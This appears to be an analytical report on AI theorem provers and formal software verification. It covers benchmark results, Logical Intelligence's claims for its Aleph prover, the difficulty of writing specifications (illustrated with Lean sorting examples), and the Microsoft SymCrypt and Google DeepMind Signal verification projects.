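The first tests whether a model can build the background theory that a proof needs. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) has 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, using theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover. The model gets the Lean statement and a proof in ordinary language, and has to supply any missing definitions and lemmas. With up to $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 (82%), followed by Claude Opus 5 with 211 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 201. All nine models failed on the same 59 tasks. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas.

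All nine models used the same simple loop of editing files, searching Mathlib and testing their work in Lean. Arnal and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with the loop but only six when it had to answer in one go without tools. On a sample of 72 tasks, it solved 43 or 44 with all its tools, 44 without the Mathlib search tool, and four when it couldn't run Lean. The textbook proof made little difference to Opus 5, which solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without it.

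Most of the benefit therefore came from Lean's repeated feedback, which any agent can use. When Arnal and colleagues replaced their loop with Claude Code, a more elaborate commercial agent, Opus 5's score rose only from 211 to 218. Aleph's planner might raise the score by more, especially on the 59 unsolved tasks, where long chains of lemmas are likely to matter.

The second benchmark consists of 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom aimed to choose the most difficult and interesting ones. A system has to prove or disprove each in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none.

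Larger budgets and repeated attempts helped somewhat. Further attempts by Epoch AI brought Astra's total to five solved problems, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra also didn't solve some of these problems consistently. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts but proved problem 548 in only one of three.

These scores may underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit while formalizing it. In an extreme example, the unit distance disproof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean. A prover that formalizes more cheaply could score higher without having better mathematical ideas, and Logical Intelligence designed Aleph for this kind of formalization work.

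Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may have seen those solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

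## What the scores show about verified software

Aleph's scores show that it is good at one step in verifying software, proving a theorem about a program when both the theorem and the program already exist. In its May press release, Logical Intelligence presented the scores as proof that automated code generation "can be formally verified for mission-critical systems", but they don't prove that. Microsoft and Google DeepMind provided better evidence for the general claim in 2026, when they used other AI agents to verify cryptographic code from widely used products.

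### From requirement to running program

Producing verified software takes five steps. The example in the table is a function that sorts a list of numbers.

| Step | Example | In the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | "Sort a list of numbers, smallest first" | Given |
| Translate it into a specification | A Lean statement about the function's output | Given, apart from the faulty PutnamBench statements that Aleph corrected |
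| Write the program in Lean, or translate existing code into Lean | The sorting function | Given, where there is a program at all |
| Prove that the program meets the specification | A proof that the Lean kernel accepts | Tested |
| Compile and run the program | The function sorts a customer's data | Not tested |

In its post on verified code, Logical Intelligence describes three levels of automation. At the lowest level, people write the specification and the program, and AI finds the proof. At the second, which the company calls "vericoding", people write only the specification, and AI writes the program and the proof. At the highest, people describe a system in ordinary language and AI does the rest. All four May scores are for work at the lowest level, assuming the Verina score is for the proof task. The "automated code generation" mentioned in the press release begins at the second level.

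### The argument for proof over review

Finding proofs, the step that Aleph performs, has historically been very expensive. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) gives the examples of the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, each of which took many person-years to verify. According to Logical Intelligence, most companies couldn't afford such work, so they tested and reviewed their code and fixed it when it broke. The company argues that this approach no longer works now that AI writes so much unchecked code. A prover that finds proofs cheaply would make verification affordable for ordinary software.

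A cheaper alternative is to have a second AI model review the first one's code. The company considers this a form of brute force, and a simple calculation supports its view. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and the reviewer finds 90. If a second reviewer also finds 90% of bugs, and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, only one bug remains. But models with similar training may miss the same bugs. If the second reviewer finds only half of the remaining ten, five are left. The developer can't tell which case applies, so there is no clear point at which to stop adding reviewers.

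Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford, similarly argues in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that existing testing tools find many problems, but a developer never knows whether the tools have found them all. Barrett has a commercial interest because he co-founded &Truth, a formal verification company, but his argument is sound.

A proof is finished when Lean's kernel accepts it. Acceptance establishes that the program, as Lean represents it, meets the specification for every input the theorem covers, no matter how unreliable the model that wrote the proof is.

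In its post on verified code, Logical Intelligence also acknowledged the main limit of this argument, which is that a proof ties the code to a formal specification but not necessarily to what people intended. In its January post about PutnamBench, the company wrote that someone has to make sure the translation into Lean is right. The press release leaves out this caveat, which matters because Lean can't check the translation. Human reviewers have to check it, or one model has to review another's work.

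### A verified sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone translates the requirement to sort a list into the specification that the output must be in order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a program can satisfy this by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. In Lean, the program and its proof are very short:

```lean
def sortList (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

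theorem sortList_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that every number in the list is less than or equal to every number after it. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so Lean accepts the proof. The proof contains no `sorry` or added axioms, and the comparator that LeanEval uses would also accept it.

The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input. It is easy to get this condition wrong too. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3], but several plausible specifications allow other answers:

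| Specification | A wrong answer it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is in order and has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is in order, has the same length, and contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in order and contains each number as often as the input does | None |

Lean's `Perm` expresses the condition in the last row. It holds when one list is a rearrangement of the other. Here is the repaired specification with a program that really sorts:

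```lean
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

def sortList : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (sortList xs)

theorem sortList_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sortList xs).Perm xs := by
  sorry
```

`place` puts a number into an ordered list just before the first number that is at least as large. `sortList` sorts everything after the first number and then places the first number in the result. A prover could replace the `sorry` by proving two lemmas, that `place` keeps an ordered list in order and that it adds exactly one copy of the new number. The theorem would be false for the program that returns an empty list, so no prover could prove it.

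The repaired specification fully determines the output, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would also satisfy it. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so that program would be too slow to use. If speed matters, it needs a separate theorem or ordinary testing.

### How well AI writes specifications

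AI systems are much worse at writing specifications than at proving theorems, at least in published tests. In the original 2025 Verina evaluation, the best model wrote sound and complete specifications for only about half of the problems. Models have improved since, but newer studies still find serious weaknesses.

*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, tested coding agents on translating 452 Python programs into Lean, deciding which theorems to state about each program, and proving them. The score for each task is the geometric mean of five factors between 0 and 1, such as whether the Lean file compiles and how much of the reference theorems' meaning the agent's theorems cover. Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. None of the three scored above 0.11 on coverage of the reference theorems. An agent that scored 0.11 on coverage and 1 on the other four factors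 in every task would score about 0.64 overall, so missing theorems alone account for much of the shortfall.

The coverage figure of 0.11 may be too low, because an agent can state useful theorems that differ from the reference ones. A language model also judged the coverage, and its ratings correlated at 0.70 with those of human raters, which is good but far from perfect. Even so, the figure suggests that the agents proved much less about the programs than an expert would want to know.

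Specifications are also hard to grade. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), researchers usually test a specification by checking whether a given program satisfies it. The faulty sorting specification would pass that test, since every correct sorting program puts its output in order. A stricter test requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a trusted one. Even the best models rarely pass it, partly because the proof itself is difficult.

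Amster and colleagues tried to detect bad specifications automatically with claimcheck, a tool that uses two language models. The first describes the formal statement in English without access to the original requirement, because a model given "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. The second compares that description with the requirement. The researchers tested the tool on correct and faulty pairs of requirements and formal statements. The verifier for Dafny, another verification language, accepted all 182 faulty pairs in that language.

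Claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty Lean statements and accepted about 87% of the correct ones. A single model that saw both sides, with the same hints about what to look for, caught 95.9% of the faulty statements but accepted only about 70% of the correct ones. Real mistakes may be harder to catch, because the researchers made the faulty statements by editing correct ones, and 293 of the 665 state the opposite of the original. Claimcheck still missed about one in nine of these, so it can help a human reviewer but shouldn't replace one for a mission-critical system.

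AI-written specifications can still be useful as long as nobody treats them as complete. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that wrote its own specifications for three real codebases with almost no human labor. The workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Such bugs are worth fixing even if the specifications that exposed them cover only a small part of what the software should do.

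Short properties are also easier to check than full specifications. Harmonic's current product page, *Aristotle*, gives the example "The response is never longer than the request", which Aristotle turns into a Lean theorem about a C program. A customer can review such a theorem fairly easily, but it guarantees only that property.

### What remains trusted after a proof

Even with a perfect specification, other things have to be right, including the translation of the code. Most production software isn't written in Lean, so a tool has to convert it first. Klaus and colleagues used two tools, Aeneas and Hax, to translate parts of Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for building cryptographic proof systems. An independent analysis had found that Hax's output doesn't always behave like the original Rust, so they used Hax only for simple functions where it was reliable. Where the tools couldn't handle Plonky3's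 more general code, the researchers wrote a simpler version and verified that instead. Such a proof applies to the production code only if the two versions are equivalent.

A proof about source code doesn't rule out a compiler bug that changes what the program does. Developers can use a verified compiler such as CompCert, but the programs it produces run slower. zkSecurity, which publishes research on cryptographic software, quotes a slowdown of about 10% to 20% from CompCert's website, compared with the ordinary compiler GCC 4 and depending on GCC's optimization setting. Developers can also verify the compiled machine code directly. Both approaches still rely on the processor to execute instructions as documented, and neither protects against faulty memory or overheating.

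A theorem also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. Klaus and colleagues proved that one Plonky3 calculation never overflows, so no intermediate result is too large for the space available. The proof assumes that every input is smaller than a number p and that p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the product of two inputs always fits in 64 bits. If another part of the program passes in p or a larger number, the theorem no longer applies, and Lean can't detect this while the program is running.

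Experience suggests that the bugs appear at such boundaries. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, which maintains Hax, looks back on a decade of work on verified cryptographic libraries, including one from Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. The large verified components remained free of bugs, but developers and users repeatedly found bugs in the unverified code around them, such as wrappers and platform-specific parts, often through ordinary review and testing. The same would probably apply to software that Aleph verifies, since a proof makes only the verified part more reliable.

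### Aleph's work for the Ethereum Foundation

Logical Intelligence's main example of real use is ArkLib, a library about SNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that let someone check the result of a long computation without repeating it. According to Lean FRO's *ArkLib*, computers on the Ethereum network will use SNARKs to validate new blocks of transactions. This software is worth verifying because a flaw could let an attacker forge a proof of invalid data.

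Neither ArkLib nor the Foundation has publicly confirmed the company's figures for Aleph's contributions. The README in Verified-zkEVM's *ArkLib* repository doesn't mention Aleph or any other AI prover. That is normal for a README and doesn't count against the claim, which anyone could check in the repository's history. The README bars unfinished proofs from the main version, apart from a list of known results whose proofs are still open to contributors. Accepted contributions should therefore be complete, but the company's page doesn't state how many of Aleph's 27 contributions the maintainers accepted.

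ArkLib mainly contains definitions of cryptographic protocols and proofs that they are secure, so it is misleading for the company to describe this as production work on "real-world code". Lean FRO notes that many of the programs that produce SNARKs in practice are written in Rust, and that engineers have to translate them into Lean before verifying them against ArkLib. Aleph's proofs may help with that work, but most are probably not about code that Ethereum runs.

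Some of the proofs may also need replacing. ArkLib has two versions of its core theory, and its developers plan to delete the older one after moving their protocols to the newer one. Hicks (2026), who leads the Foundation's verification team, called the wider system the team is verifying "large, complex, and unstable". Proofs about changing software need continual repair, and none of the four benchmarks measures how well Aleph repairs proofs.

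The best independent evidence of Aleph's usefulness comes from Klaus and colleagues, who work at Runtime Verification and received funding from the Foundation. In February 2026, Aleph proved two theorems about a Plonky3 function. The function decides how many halvings to do in one round of a protocol that repeatedly halves a problem. For example, if the limit is three per round, the function returns three when the problem needs six more halvings and two when it needs only two.

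Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the limit per round, and that it never exceeds the number of halvings still needed. Both facts are fairly simple, because the function returns the smaller of two numbers. Aleph did recognize that one assumption in the first theorem was unnecessary. The researchers had stated six theorems about the function. The other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof in May, and it is unclear whether Aleph had attempted them.

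The second theorem also has a small specification gap. Klaus and colleagues describe the theorem as a general limit, but the Lean statement covers only calls in which no further input is due to join the protocol. The same limit holds in the other calls because the function takes a minimum there too, though Aleph's theorem doesn't prove this. The gap is harmless here, but it shows how easily a formal statement can be narrower than its English description.

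Klaus and colleagues found that Aleph and Aristotle reliably handled simple arithmetic and reasoning about a program's branches. People still had to write the specifications, choose assumptions about outside code, and find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The researchers concluded that AI provers raised productivity but "did not change the fundamental shape of the verification effort". Their sample was small, and provers have improved since. But Aleph had solved 668 PutnamBench problems by the time of the study, so people still had to do this work even when its mathematics score was nearly perfect.

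Even less is known about Aleph's other users. In May, Logical Intelligence didn't name its pilot participants or give any results. It wrote that Aleph was already replacing manual work that normally takes months, but gave no example. Harmonic, by contrast, lists two case studies for Aristotle, one on a chip design and one on a C library. Logical Intelligence does not appear to have launched the promised Aleph beta by early December.

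### SymCrypt and Signal

*Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft has published complete proofs for its Rust versions of SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already use this code.

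The project covers every step from requirement to running program. The requirement is a public standard, which AI agents help translate into Lean. The translation follows the standard's structure closely so that experts can compare the two line by line. Engineers can also run this Lean specification on official test cases, which would expose a mistake like the empty list. Aeneas then translates Microsoft's Rust code into Lean, and agents help prove that the code matches the specification. Engineers can see each theorem and its assumptions on a dashboard without opening Lean. When the code changes, Microsoft can regenerate the Lean version and check the proofs again.

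People still review the specifications, the main theorems and the models of special processor instructions. Microsoft reports that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it gives no figures. Cryptography is also unusually well suited to verification because it has detailed public standards. A company that wants to verify its factory controls or trading software may have to write the first precise description of what the software should do.

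Google DeepMind reported a larger project in November. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol, in *AlphaProof Code*. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, although the summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler or on a translation from Rust. However, they rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Those trusted lines are still a lot to review, even though there is only about one for every 250 lines of proof.

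Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, an AI-assisted German news article, reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. Schock also reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the software, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure. This is a good test of a specification as well as a prover, because an overly weak specification would have allowed the bugs.

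*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the researchers verified a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. A separate public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Lean FRO (2026) describes it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Klaus and colleagues plan to take part.
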